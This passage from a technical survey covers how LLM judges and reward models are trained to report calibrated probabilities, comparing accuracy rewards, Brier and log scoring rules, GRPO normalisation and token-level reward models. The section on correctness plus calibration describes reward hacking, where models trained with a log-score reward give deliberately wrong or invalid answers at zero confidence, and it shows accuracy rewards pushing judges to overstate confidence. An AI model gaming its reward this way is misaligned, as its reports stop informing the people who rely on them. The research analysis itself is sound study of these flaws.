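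Taking a majority on each comparison breaks that link. A response that people prefer to every anchor 60% of the time has an expected 4.8 wins out of 8 with one verdict per comparison, but 6.6 with eight votes per comparison (ties count as wins). Self-competitive ranking with votes goes further by merging the comparisons into one consistent order and giving each response a reward of 0.1 for every response below it. The eight rewards are then always 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.7, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different. Reward differences in this version therefore cannot reflect quality gaps, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that they should and that their method achieves this. This version still trained a better policy than the one with single verdicts, which suggests that for this kind of training, a more reliable order mattered more than information about the size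 of each preference.

### Deciding when to reason

A verdict token that comes before any reasoning has not collapsed, and its probability can still be useful. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, have a 14-billion-parameter judge state a verdict immediately and measure the margin

$$c = \left|\log \frac{\pi(\text{A})}{\pi(\text{B})}\right|.$$

Accuracy rose steadily with the margin across three training datasets covering chat, code and mathematics. CAMEL therefore accepts the first verdict when $c$ is at least 5. Otherwise the judge writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict.

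| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| Reflect when margin is below 5 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| Always reflect | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

The gate keeps about 70% of the average gain from reflection and skips the extra text on easy pairs. (The paper's headline figure of 82.9% belongs to the version that always reflects.)

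The same numbers show that the margins are not honest. An honest margin of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so at most 0.7% of the verdicts that pass the gate should be wrong. Reflecting on them could then add at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, but on RM-Bench it added 2.3. The margin sorts pairs well, but the first verdict is overconfident in the range that matters most for the gate. Recalibrating the margin on similar held-out pairs would fix the threshold.

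A confidence threshold can also fail to catch verdicts that ignore conflicting evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a panel of language models fact-checked claims, some with evidence on both sides. The panel's confidence was fairly well calibrated for verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", with an expected calibration error of 0.07. Yet no threshold tested could usefully separate correct verdicts from those where the panel picked a side despite conflicting evidence.

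CAMEL gained little from reflection when it was trained only to imitate verdicts. After supervised training on the labels alone, adding reflection raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 76.4%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final verdict, reflection raised it from 79.2% to 82.7%.

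## Judges trained by reinforcement learning: accuracy rewards and scoring-rule rewards

Developers who train a judge by reinforcement learning usually reward it as CAMEL does, for a correct final verdict. The judge writes some reasoning and a verdict, then earns 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. *REAL* (2026), a paper on training language-model judges, describes this as the common reward whenever a ground-truth label exists. It works well for accuracy, but it gives the judge an incentive to exaggerate its confidence. Developers can instead have the judge state a probability and reward it using a scoring rule.

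### Rewarding the right verdict

Suppose a judge says "A" with probability $q$ on a pair where people prefer A with probability $p^*$. Its expected reward is

$$q\,p^* + (1-q)(1-p^*) = 1 - p^* + (2p^* - 1)\,q.$$

Under an accuracy reward, the expected reward is linear in $q$, the probability that the judge says "A". The best choice is therefore $q = 1$ whenever $p^*$, the true probability that the label is "A", exceeds 0.5. On a 70–30 pair, a judge that says "A" 70% of the time matches the label 58% of the time, while one that always says "A" matches it 70% of the time. The reward is one minus the absolute error between $q$ and the label, which is an improper scoring rule because the judge earns more on average by choosing $q = 1$ than by reporting $p^*$.

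Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to $b$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The optimal log odds of "A" are then the starting log odds plus $(2p^*-1)/b$. For a judge that starts undecided, this gives:

| Penalty $b$ | $p^* = 0.51$ | $p^* = 0.6$ | $p^* = 0.7$ | $p^* = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
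| 0.01 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $b = 0.5$ the judge is nearly honest about mild preferences, but only because $(2p^*-1)/0.5$ approximates the log odds near an even split. Penalties that strong are unusual. The shift is linear in $p^*$, so in theory one could undo it. At $b = 0.01$, however, no realistic number of sampled verdicts could distinguish log odds of 40 (for $p^* = 0.7$) from log odds of 60 (for $p^* = 0.8$). If the judge reasons first, the same formula describes the share of its texts that end in "A". Averaging over rationales would recover $p^*$ from a perfect imitator, but with this judge it returns 0.98 when $p^* = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$.

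The published measurements come mostly from question answering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When asked for its confidence afterwards, the model nearly always gave a figure above 90%, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model that always reports 100% confidence and is wrong 37% of the time would have the same scores. ECE had fallen from 0.53 because the model got more answers right. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

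In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics raised the average probability it gave its own sampled answers from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But ordinary ECE over five benchmarks fell from 0.311 to 0.248, again because accuracy improved, so a developer who watched only ECE would have missed the rise in overconfidence.

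Ma and colleagues also argue that, without a bonus for randomness, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single output. This is true of a preference judge's verdict, because one verdict earns more reward on average whenever preferences on a pair are not evenly split. The claim is too strong for mathematics, where a model can spread its probability over several correct solutions without losing reward.

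Some developers may be correcting for this without publishing it. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 are large models whose training relied on AI comparisons of responses, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found nothing in their technical reports about whether the judges' scores were calibrated.

### Charging for confidence

One fix keeps the verdict format and changes the reward. When the judge gives verdict $a$, it earns $c_a - \pi(a)$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(a)$ is the probability the judge gave that verdict. If 70% of labels for a pair favour "A" and the judge says "A" with probability $q = 0.9$, saying "A" earns $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$ on average and saying "B" earns $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, so training moves probability towards "B". This shift stops at $q = 0.7$, where both verdicts earn zero on average. *SanSi* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026),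 both about models that choose among fixed options, show that the average update follows half the gradient of the Brier score.

This works because the usual training method ignores the reward's dependence on the model's parameters. *REAL* points out that the standard derivation of the policy gradient assumes there is no such dependence, but here the reward depends on the parameters through $\pi(a)$. Code that treats the reward as a fixed number still brings $q$ to 0.7, while a method that maximised the expected reward, $(2q-1)(p^*-q)$, would bring it to 0.6. The difference matters for a judge that reasons first, because the reward then also selects among rationales, and on a 70–30 pair it favours those that leave $q$ at 0.6.

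In three training runs, *SanSi* matched a supervised loss on accuracy (about 72%) and had a slightly lower expected calibration error each time. But *Narrow Decision Models* argues that when the label is known, one can apply the scoring rule directly and avoid the noise of sampling. Ordinary log-loss training already does this for a judge that writes only a verdict token.

### Writing the probability as a number

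*Judging with Confidence* has the judge write optional reasoning and then a number $q$, the probability that a particular one of the two responses is better. With $z = 1$ if the label favours that response, the reward is one of

$$R_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - (q - z)^2, \qquad R_{\text{log}} = z\log q' + (1-z)\log(1-q'),$$

where $q'$ is $q$ clipped to lie between 0.001 and 0.999. If a program cannot read a valid number from the output, the judge earns 0 under the Brier reward and $\log 0.001$, about −6.9, under the log reward.

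The constant 1 in the Brier reward keeps a judge from doing better by writing gibberish, which gets a reward of 0, than by answering honestly. Without the constant, an honest judge would expect −0.21 on a 70–30 pair. With it, the judge expects 0.79, and gibberish gets no more than the worst readable answer.

The paper proves that the best possible judge always writes a readable number, always writes the same number for a given pair, and always writes $p^*$ (clipped, for the log reward). For the Brier reward, let $s$ be the chance that the output is readable and $Q$ the number in it, which may vary from sample to sample. The expected reward is

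$$s\left[\,1 - p^*(1-p^*) - (\mathbb{E}\,Q - p^*)^2 - \mathrm{Var}\,Q\,\right].$$

The last two terms vanish only if the judge always writes $p^*$. The bracket is then positive, so the judge does best with $s = 1$. The log reward gives the same result because the expected log score is concave.

The variance term makes a big difference for a judge that reasons. Suppose the correct probability is 0.7, and 70% of the judge's rationales end in 1.0 while 30% end in 0.0. The average is right, but the expected reward is only 0.58, compared with 0.79 if every rationale ended in 0.7. The reward therefore encourages the judge to express its uncertainty in each number rather than by varying its answer across rationales, so a single sample reveals it.

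In the paper's experiments, the supervised judge learned to write the vote shares for 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the reinforcement-learning judge trained on 50,000 prompts with one label each. The test set had another 1,000 prompts with ten labels each.

Gemini-2.5-Flash supplied the labels, playing one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate, an advocate of concision or an everyday user. The everyday user carried four times the weight of each other persona. $p^*$ is therefore the chance that Gemini, in a randomly chosen persona, prefers a response. In the table below, "distance" is the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the vote share, and "agreement" is the percentage of verdicts that match the majority.

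| Method | Gemma-2-9B: distance | Agreement | ECE | Brier | Qwen-2.5-7B: distance | Agreement | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained judge* | | | | | | | | |
| Stated probability | 0.126 | 77.7 | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 67.2 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Stated, after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9 | 0.087 | 0.145 | 0.157 | 72.4 | 0.169 | 0.197 |
| Share of 10 sampled verdicts | 0.125 | 78.5 | 0.140 | 0.155 | 0.192 | 70.9 | 0.217 | 0.231 |
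| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.122 | 79.2 | 0.137 | 0.151 | 0.184 | 72.5 | 0.208 | 0.221 |
| Verdict-token probability | 0.116 | 80.7 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.178 | 73.8 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| *Token probability, corrected* | | | | | | | | |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7 | **0.083** | 0.122 | 0.117 | 74.0 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.138 | 77.5 | 0.160 | 0.173 | 0.155 | 76.3 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
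| Batch calibration | 0.115 | 81.0 | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 74.0 | 0.213 | 0.216 |
| *Trained judge* | | | | | | | | |
| Supervised, vote shares | 0.097 | 83.1 | 0.097 | 0.126 | 0.114 | 82.6 | 0.134 | 0.139 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 0.103 | 82.1 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.103 | 81.2 | 0.110 | 0.132 |
| Brier reward | **0.076** | **87.1** | 0.088 | **0.095** | **0.089** | **85.8** | **0.102** | **0.110** |
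| Log reward | 0.093 | 85.5 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 82.4 | 0.147 | 0.147 |

The strongest alternative is temperature scaling, which divides the untrained judge's logits by one constant fitted on held-out pairs. On Gemma, it had a lower ECE than the Brier-trained judge (0.083 against 0.088) but a higher Brier score (0.122 against 0.095). The trained judge was better at picking the preferred response, which lowers the Brier score but not necessarily ECE.

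Neither of those columns measures honesty, though, because the team computed them against the majority of the ten labels and dropped ties. When $p^* = 0.7$, that majority favours the more popular response about 95% of the time, so an honest report of 0.7 looks underconfident by 0.25. Only the distance column bears on $p^*$. The Brier-trained judge has the smallest distance on both models, while the log-trained judge does slightly worse than temperature scaling on both.

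Even the best judge, Gemma, is far from an honest estimator of preference. Its stated probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.076 against vote shares that are each based on ten labels. Sampling noise in those shares accounts for at most 0.025 of this, so the root-mean-square error in the stated probabilities is at least about 0.23.

The paper attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to the greater variety of prompts. A further run supports this explanation. A Qwen judge trained with the Brier reward on the smaller set of 5,000 prompts did better than the untrained model but worse than the judge trained on 50,000.

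Training also reduced position bias. With the Brier reward, the probabilities Qwen stated for the same response in the two orders differed by an average of 0.10, down from 0.35. The tests against human judgments are more limited. On 1,000 pairs with three human annotators each, the Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but this measures only accuracy. In a separate test on 900 chatbot prompts, people preferred one model's responses 43% of the time, and the closest judge predicted 37%.

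### How normalisation can undo a proper reward

*Judging with Confidence* trains its judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that earn more than the group average. Standard GRPO divides each output's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When labels are noisy, this division can remove the incentive that a proper scoring rule gives the judge to report honest probabilities.

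Suppose the judge's probabilities for a pair cluster closely around some value. If the label is 1, higher probabilities get higher rewards. After the rewards are centered and divided by their standard deviation, a probability one standard deviation above the average gets an advantage of about +1 under any smooth scoring rule. If the label is 0, the same probability gets about −1. Since the label is 1 with probability $p^*$, the average advantage is about $p^* - (1-p^*) = 2p^* - 1$, which is positive whenever $p^*$ exceeds 0.5, even if the judge is already far too confident. The division removes the Brier score's disproportionate penalty for large misses, which is what distinguishes it from absolute error.

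Bereket and Leskovec observed this drift in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). In a synthetic task with 20 categories and a log reward, a model trained with standard GRPO moved to the highest or lowest probability available for each category, and its ECE was 0.239. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced ECE to 0.002. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the results of gene experiments, ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way. Two other common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, which do not use this division, produced well-calibrated models. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, shows that with several possible outcomes the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

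*Judging with Confidence* doesn't mention changing this step. Its judges' probabilities may therefore have been drifting towards 0 and 1 when training stopped after one pass through the data. Scoring the judges against majority labels would have made this drift look like an improvement.

### Correctness plus calibration

Unlike a judge that rates a given pair, a question-answering model chooses the answer whose probability it then states. A scoring rule alone does not favor choosing a correct answer. If the reward is just the negative Brier score, a model can earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy, and its accuracy fell to zero.

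Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds 1 for a correct answer:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}])^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence is still $q = p$, because the added term doesn't depend on $q$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model does best to give its most likely answer. A log score lacks this second property:

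| Chance $p$ that the answer is correct | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Expected rewards when the stated confidence equals $p$.)

With the log score, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right gets a higher expected reward by giving a certainly wrong answer with confidence 0. Raising the bonus for correctness lowers this threshold but never removes it, because the log score is unbounded. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general condition for avoiding this problem. Under a proper reward, a correct answer stated with confidence 0 must receive at least as much reward as a wrong answer stated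 with confidence 0. RLCR just passes, because the correct answer receives $1 - 1 = 0$ and the wrong one also receives 0. Doubling the Brier term lowers the correct answer's reward to −1, so even a bounded score fails if its weight is too large.

Damani and colleagues produced the exploit in a toy task, where a model sees a few draws from five options and predicts the next one. Trained with the log version, the model almost always answered "−1", an invalid option, with confidence 0. Its calibration was perfect and its accuracy was zero. On HotpotQA, however, they saw no sign of the exploit. Tan and colleagues did find it on real questions, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

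| Accuracy (%) after training | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + log × 0.19 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 |

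On the modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell proportionally more on the harder ones, as the theory predicts. But the model kept answering hard BigMath questions that it got wrong about 70% of the time, so training does not always produce cheating even when the reward gives an incentive for it. The last row still fails the condition in principle, but only for confidence below about 0.5%, and clipping stated confidence at that level fixes this.

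In the original experiments on HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the correctness-only reward, while accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On the six other datasets, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still high. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward in a different notation ($2q - q^2$ if correct, $-q^2$ if wrong), and ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly.

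Ma and colleagues argue that such combined rewards reduce accuracy, because for an overconfident model the two goals push its parameters in opposite directions. In their tests, RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 40.0% for correctness alone. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, and over all five benchmarks the scores were closer, at 56.5% and 57.4%.

Their own method rewards the answer and the confidence separately, but the confidence reward again uses absolute error. Its target mixes the success rate across a group of sampled answers with the correctness of the current answer. With equal weights and a 70% success rate, the target is 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong, so the best confidence to report is 0.85. Their "statistical optimality" theorem assumes a strictly proper rule, which this reward is not. The method still had a slightly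 lower average ECE than RLCR (0.128 against 0.139).

### The exploit with only two verdicts

A preference judge could use RLCR's format by naming the better response and stating its confidence in that verdict. The exploit disappears because neither verdict is certain to be wrong unless people are unanimous. On a 70–30 pair, with the log score and a bonus of 1, the average reward is $0.70 - 0.61 = 0.09$ for "A, 70% confident" and $0.30 - 0.61 = -0.31$ for "B, 30% confident". The calibration term is the same for both because the log score treats the two outcomes symmetrically. The average reward for the better verdict is therefore higher by $2p^* - 1$ times the bonus, for any positive bonus.

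Without a bonus, both statements earn the judge the same expected reward. This is harmless, since both mean that people prefer A 70% of the time. With a bonus, the judge always names the majority's choice, which is also harmless because the stated confidence still gives $p^*$. A scoring rule that treats the two outcomes differently could favour the wrong verdict, so the bonus would have to be large enough to offset that.

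The exploit returns if the program that reads the verdicts also accepts "tie" but the labels never contain ties. Under the log score, declaring a tie with confidence 0 earns 0, while an honest verdict on a 60–40 pair earns $0.60 - 0.67 = -0.07$. The judge would do better to declare a tie on every pair closer than about 65–35. With RLCR's Brier term, the honest verdict earns 0.36, so the judge has no reason to avoid it. The format in *Judging with Confidence* is safer still, because the judge always states the probability of the same event and unreadable output earns the minimum.

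### Five proper rules, five forecasters

All strictly proper rules have the same optimum, but they penalise errors differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, using one of five rules as the reward for each version. They then tested each version on 965 other questions, 28.5% of which resolved to yes. To keep the rewards proper, they left out GRPO's division and the KL penalty. The penalty distorts the reward less than the division does. With a Brier reward, $b = 0.01$ and no initial leaning, it would leave a model's stated probabilities scattered around the true probability with a standard deviation of 0.07.

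The rules include the log, Brier and spherical scores, and two from a family that concentrates the penalty in a chosen range. Beta(2,8) concentrates it on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) near 0.5. The second column shows how heavily each rule penalises a small error when the true probability is 0.1, relative to the same error when it is 0.5. This ratio follows from the curvature of the convex function $\phi$ that generates the rule.

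| Reward | Penalty at 0.1 relative to 0.5 | Brier score | Log score (as a loss) | ECE | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | 0.165 | **0.513** | **0.043** | 454 |
| Brier | 1 | **0.165** | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.48 | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | – | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

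Beta(8,8) did worst on every measure of probability. Its penalty nearly vanishes at low probabilities, where many of these forecasts belong, so forecasts of 5% and 15% were penalized almost equally. The rule is strictly proper, but its optimum is so flat there that 200 training steps did not reach it. The same rule might do better for a reward model, because the probabilities for preference pairs in random order are symmetric around 0.5 and often close to it.

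The gaps among the other four rules are too small to rank them, since each had only one training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained the log and Brier versions three times each, the tiny lead in Brier score reversed, with the log-trained models averaging 0.1651 and the Brier-trained ones 0.1662. The log-trained models also had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), whereas in *Judging with Confidence* the Brier reward had been better on every measure. In a statistical model of the errors across these repeated runs, the Brier-trained forecasts consistently contained more information about which events would happen, while the log-trained ones had less systematic bias and less random variation.

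## Token-level and step-level objectives

Every objective so far concerns complete responses. But a policy writes one token at a time, and a single reward at the end of a 500-token answer gives little indication of which tokens contributed to it. Researchers have therefore built reward models that score each token or reasoning step, mostly using the same whole-response labels. The loss determines what these scores mean, and the most common loss is strictly proper for the pair of responses but leaves the individual token scores almost completely undetermined.

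### Token rewards that add up to a score

The simplest token-level model gives each token a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the response and $a_t$ is the next token. It adds up the rewards for each of the two responses being compared and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry loss. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this sum as the classical choice. As with any Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the difference between the totals is an honest estimate of $p^*$ at the optimum, provided scalar scores can represent the preferences.

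The token rewards are another matter. Take any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that equals zero for every finished response, and change the rewards to

$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When we add these up over a response of $T$ tokens, each intermediate value of $\Phi$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r'(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) - \Phi(s_0).$$

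Both responses start from the same prompt $s_0$, so the last term cancels in the gap. The predicted probability for every pair therefore stays the same, and so does the loss on any dataset. Reinforcement-learning researchers call $\Phi$ a *potential*.

Suppose a three-token response has rewards 1, 0, 0 and its rival has a total reward of 0.15. The gap is 0.85, so the model predicts a 70% chance that the first response is preferred. If $\Phi$ is −1 after the first and second tokens and 0 at the start and end, the rewards become 0, 0, 1, and the prediction is still 70%. The credit has moved from the first token to the last, and no amount of preference data can show which assignment is right. More generally, one can choose any rewards for all the tokens except the last, then set the last token's reward to keep the total the same.

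*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for reward models that score partial responses after training only on complete ones. The paper studies a technique in which a frozen language model proposes next tokens and a reward model helps choose among them. A reward model that gives every unfinished response zero can still fit the preference data perfectly, but it has no influence on the text until the final token. A real network is unlikely to be so extreme, because it scores partial and complete responses with the same weights, but its scores for partial responses then depend on how it generalises from complete ones.

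Other ways of combining token rewards don't help much. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) considers an average and a soft maximum as well as a sum, because a sum of positive rewards favours long responses. All three ignore order, so they give token rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 the same score. Averaging also leaves the token rewards less determined, because adding the same constant to every token's reward in every response doesn't change the difference between any two responses' scores.

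### When the ambiguity matters

Adding a potential to the token rewards is harmless for some uses. *RED* (2024), which redistributes a reward model's score over tokens, includes a short proof that a potential leaves the *advantage* unchanged. A token's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at that point, counting all later rewards. Adding a potential lowers the values of the token and the average choice by the same amount, $\Phi(s_t)$, so the difference between them stays the same. A policy trained on exact advantages would therefore learn the same thing from token rewards of 1, 0, 0 as from 0, 0, 1.

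This protection requires later rewards to count in full. With a discount of 0.9 per token, the first token's return is 1 under one set of rewards and 0.81 under the other. The protection disappears entirely if a method treats each token's reward as the token's complete return, uses that reward to choose between partial responses, or shows it to a person as an explanation.

One can also remove the ambiguity by adding a constraint. DPO does this without trying. Its token reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$, and since $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the next token,

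$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta} = 1$$

at every point in the text. Only one potential satisfies this. At the last token the constraint fixes $\Phi$ just before it, that value fixes $\Phi$ one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. With unlimited data on complete responses, DPO's token rewards are therefore unique. They measure how far the best policy under the KL penalty would raise each token's log-probability, multiplied by $\beta$. The same human preferences would give different token rewards with a different reference model.

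*Se-DPO* (2026) accordingly calls this decomposition a convention. It also notes that, in practice, a large token reward may reflect either a learned preference or just noise at a point where the reference model's prediction was uncertain.

Other methods use information from outside the preference labels. *TGDPO* replaces $\beta$ with a value that varies by token according to an existing token-level reward, but its preference model still concerns whole responses. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai et al., 2024) estimates each token's importance from two contrasting language models, one biased towards high-reward tokens and one towards low-reward tokens. Tokens that are more probable under the first model than under the second get more weight in the winning response and less in the losing one. This may well focus training on the right tokens. But a response's weights now depend on whether it wins or loses,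 so reversing the label changes more than the sign of the gap, and the sigmoid of the gap no longer estimates $p^*$.

### Q-RM

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, make the most ambitious claim for token rewards, which is that their model, Q-RM, learns the value of each token from whole-response preferences alone. In their derivation, the token values are identifiable at first but later stop being so.

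It starts with a *discriminative policy* $\phi$, a distribution over next tokens that comes from a softmax of logits $Z(s, a)$. This policy only evaluates tokens and never has to write text. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the best achievable future reward after writing token $a$, including a bonus for randomness, and $V^*(s)$ the corresponding value before choosing a token. With $s'$ for the text once $a$ has been added, two standard equations hold at the optimum:

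$$Q^*(s, a) = V^*(s) + \beta \log \phi^*(a \mid s), \qquad r(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s').$$

Combining them gives

$$r(s, a) = V^*(s) - V^*(s') + \beta \log \phi^*(a \mid s).$$

The two $V^*$ terms form a potential difference, so they would cancel between the two responses if the log-probabilities were summed over tokens. A Bradley-Terry loss on those sums would then determine $\phi^*$ in the same way that DPO determines its policy. Chen and colleagues average over the tokens instead, to avoid favouring long responses. For a chosen response of $N$ tokens and a rejected one of $M$, averaging leaves the term $V^*(s_0)\left(\frac{1}{N} - \frac{1}{M}\right)$, which is zero only when the lengths match.

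Computing $\log \phi^*$ also requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. Chen and colleagues drop this normalising term, apart from the largest logit. They argue that an optimal policy is nearly deterministic, in which case the remainder is close to zero, and they report an average entropy of only 0.078 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The loss that remains is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_t Z(s^w_t, a^w_t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_t Z(s^l_t, a^l_t)\right] - \gamma\right),$$

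where $w$ marks the chosen response and $l$ the rejected one. The offset $\gamma$ collects the leftover length term and the largest logits. It should differ from pair to pair, but they fix it at 2, with $\beta = 0.2$.

Without the normalising term, the loss is a Bradley-Terry loss on averaged token scores, and any potential can again move credit from one token to another. The loss also doesn't depend on the logits of tokens that appear in neither response, so it cannot make the trained logits match those of a nearly deterministic policy, which is the assumption that justified dropping the term.

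The fixed offset causes a smaller problem. In the derivation, $\gamma$ changes sign when the two responses swap places. A constant can't do this, so the fixed offset acts as a margin. For a pair with $p^* = 0.7$, the optimal scaled gap is 2.31. Converting this gap back to a probability gives 0.91 with the plain sigmoid, 0.58 with Q-RM's formula, and the correct 0.70 with the link for a constant margin. This hardly matters in the mathematics experiments, because the chosen response is always correct and the rejected one always wrong.

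What the loss leaves open, the starting model and the network's habits of generalisation have to settle. Chen and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and they list the dependence on a strong starting model among their limitations. The resulting scores were useful. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt was:

| Reward model | GSM8K, PPO | MATH, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, REINFORCE |
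|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 66.3 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO token rewards | 68.7 | 27.4 | 68.5 | 26.6 |
| Averaged token rewards (2023 method) | 66.1 | 30.9 | 65.0 | 29.2 |
| Q-RM | **72.2** | **33.0** | **72.1** | **34.5** |

(PPO and REINFORCE are two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Before this training, the policy solved 63.1% of GSM8K and 27.6% of MATH.)

The results on general instructions were less clear. Q-RM had the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with REINFORCE (29.3%), but with PPO its win rate was lower than the 2023 method's (27.2% vs. 28.9%). The standard errors are about 1.4 points.

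The whole-response model and the DPO rewards both ranked GSM8K test pairs more accurately than Q-RM, yet they trained worse policies. This makes sense if pair accuracy measures only the total reward, while the policy depends on how that total is spread across tokens. Q-RM depends on the spread more than most, because its REINFORCE version uses each token's standardised score as the whole return from that point on. Under that rule, token scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 train different policies even though their totals are equal. The experiments are good evidence that a large language model can spread credit sensibly, but they don't show that the preference data determined how it was spread.

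### Comparing responses position by position

Another approach applies the label directly to partial responses. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses after the same number of tokens, assume that the winner's opening beats the loser's, and train a Bradley-Terry model on the openings. They concede that human annotators would find these openings hard to compare and that most datasets contain no such comparisons.

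The label still says which complete response won, so under a strictly proper loss the optimum at position $t$ is

$$q_t = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid \text{the first } t \text{ tokens of each}),$$

averaged over the ways in which the responses in the dataset continue. Rashid and colleagues prove a version of this. If the responses come in random order, $q_0$ is 0.5, and once both are complete $q_t$ is $p^*$. In between, honest values rise and fall but have no predictable drift, because the average of $q_{t+1}$ over the possible next tokens is $q_t$. A developer could test a trained model for that.

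Unlike the token rewards above, these are probabilities, but they describe what tends to follow an opening. If responses that begin with an apology lose 60% of their comparisons, the apology gets a win probability of 0.4, even if something later in the response causes every loss.

The proof also assumes a sufficiently expressive reward model, but one score per opening is usually not expressive enough, even when complete responses follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose opening A always leads to a response with a score of 0, opening C always leads to a score of 1, and opening B leads to 4 or −4 with equal probability. Then A beats B half the time and C beats B 52% of the time. Any scores for the openings that fit these two facts imply that C beats A 52% of the time, but C actually beats A 73% of the time.

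Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, train the policy itself this way. They posit a Bradley-Terry model of individual tokens, in which the winning response's next token beats the losing response's next token with probability

$$\sigma\big(S(s^w_t, a^w_t) - S(s^l_t, a^l_t)\big)$$

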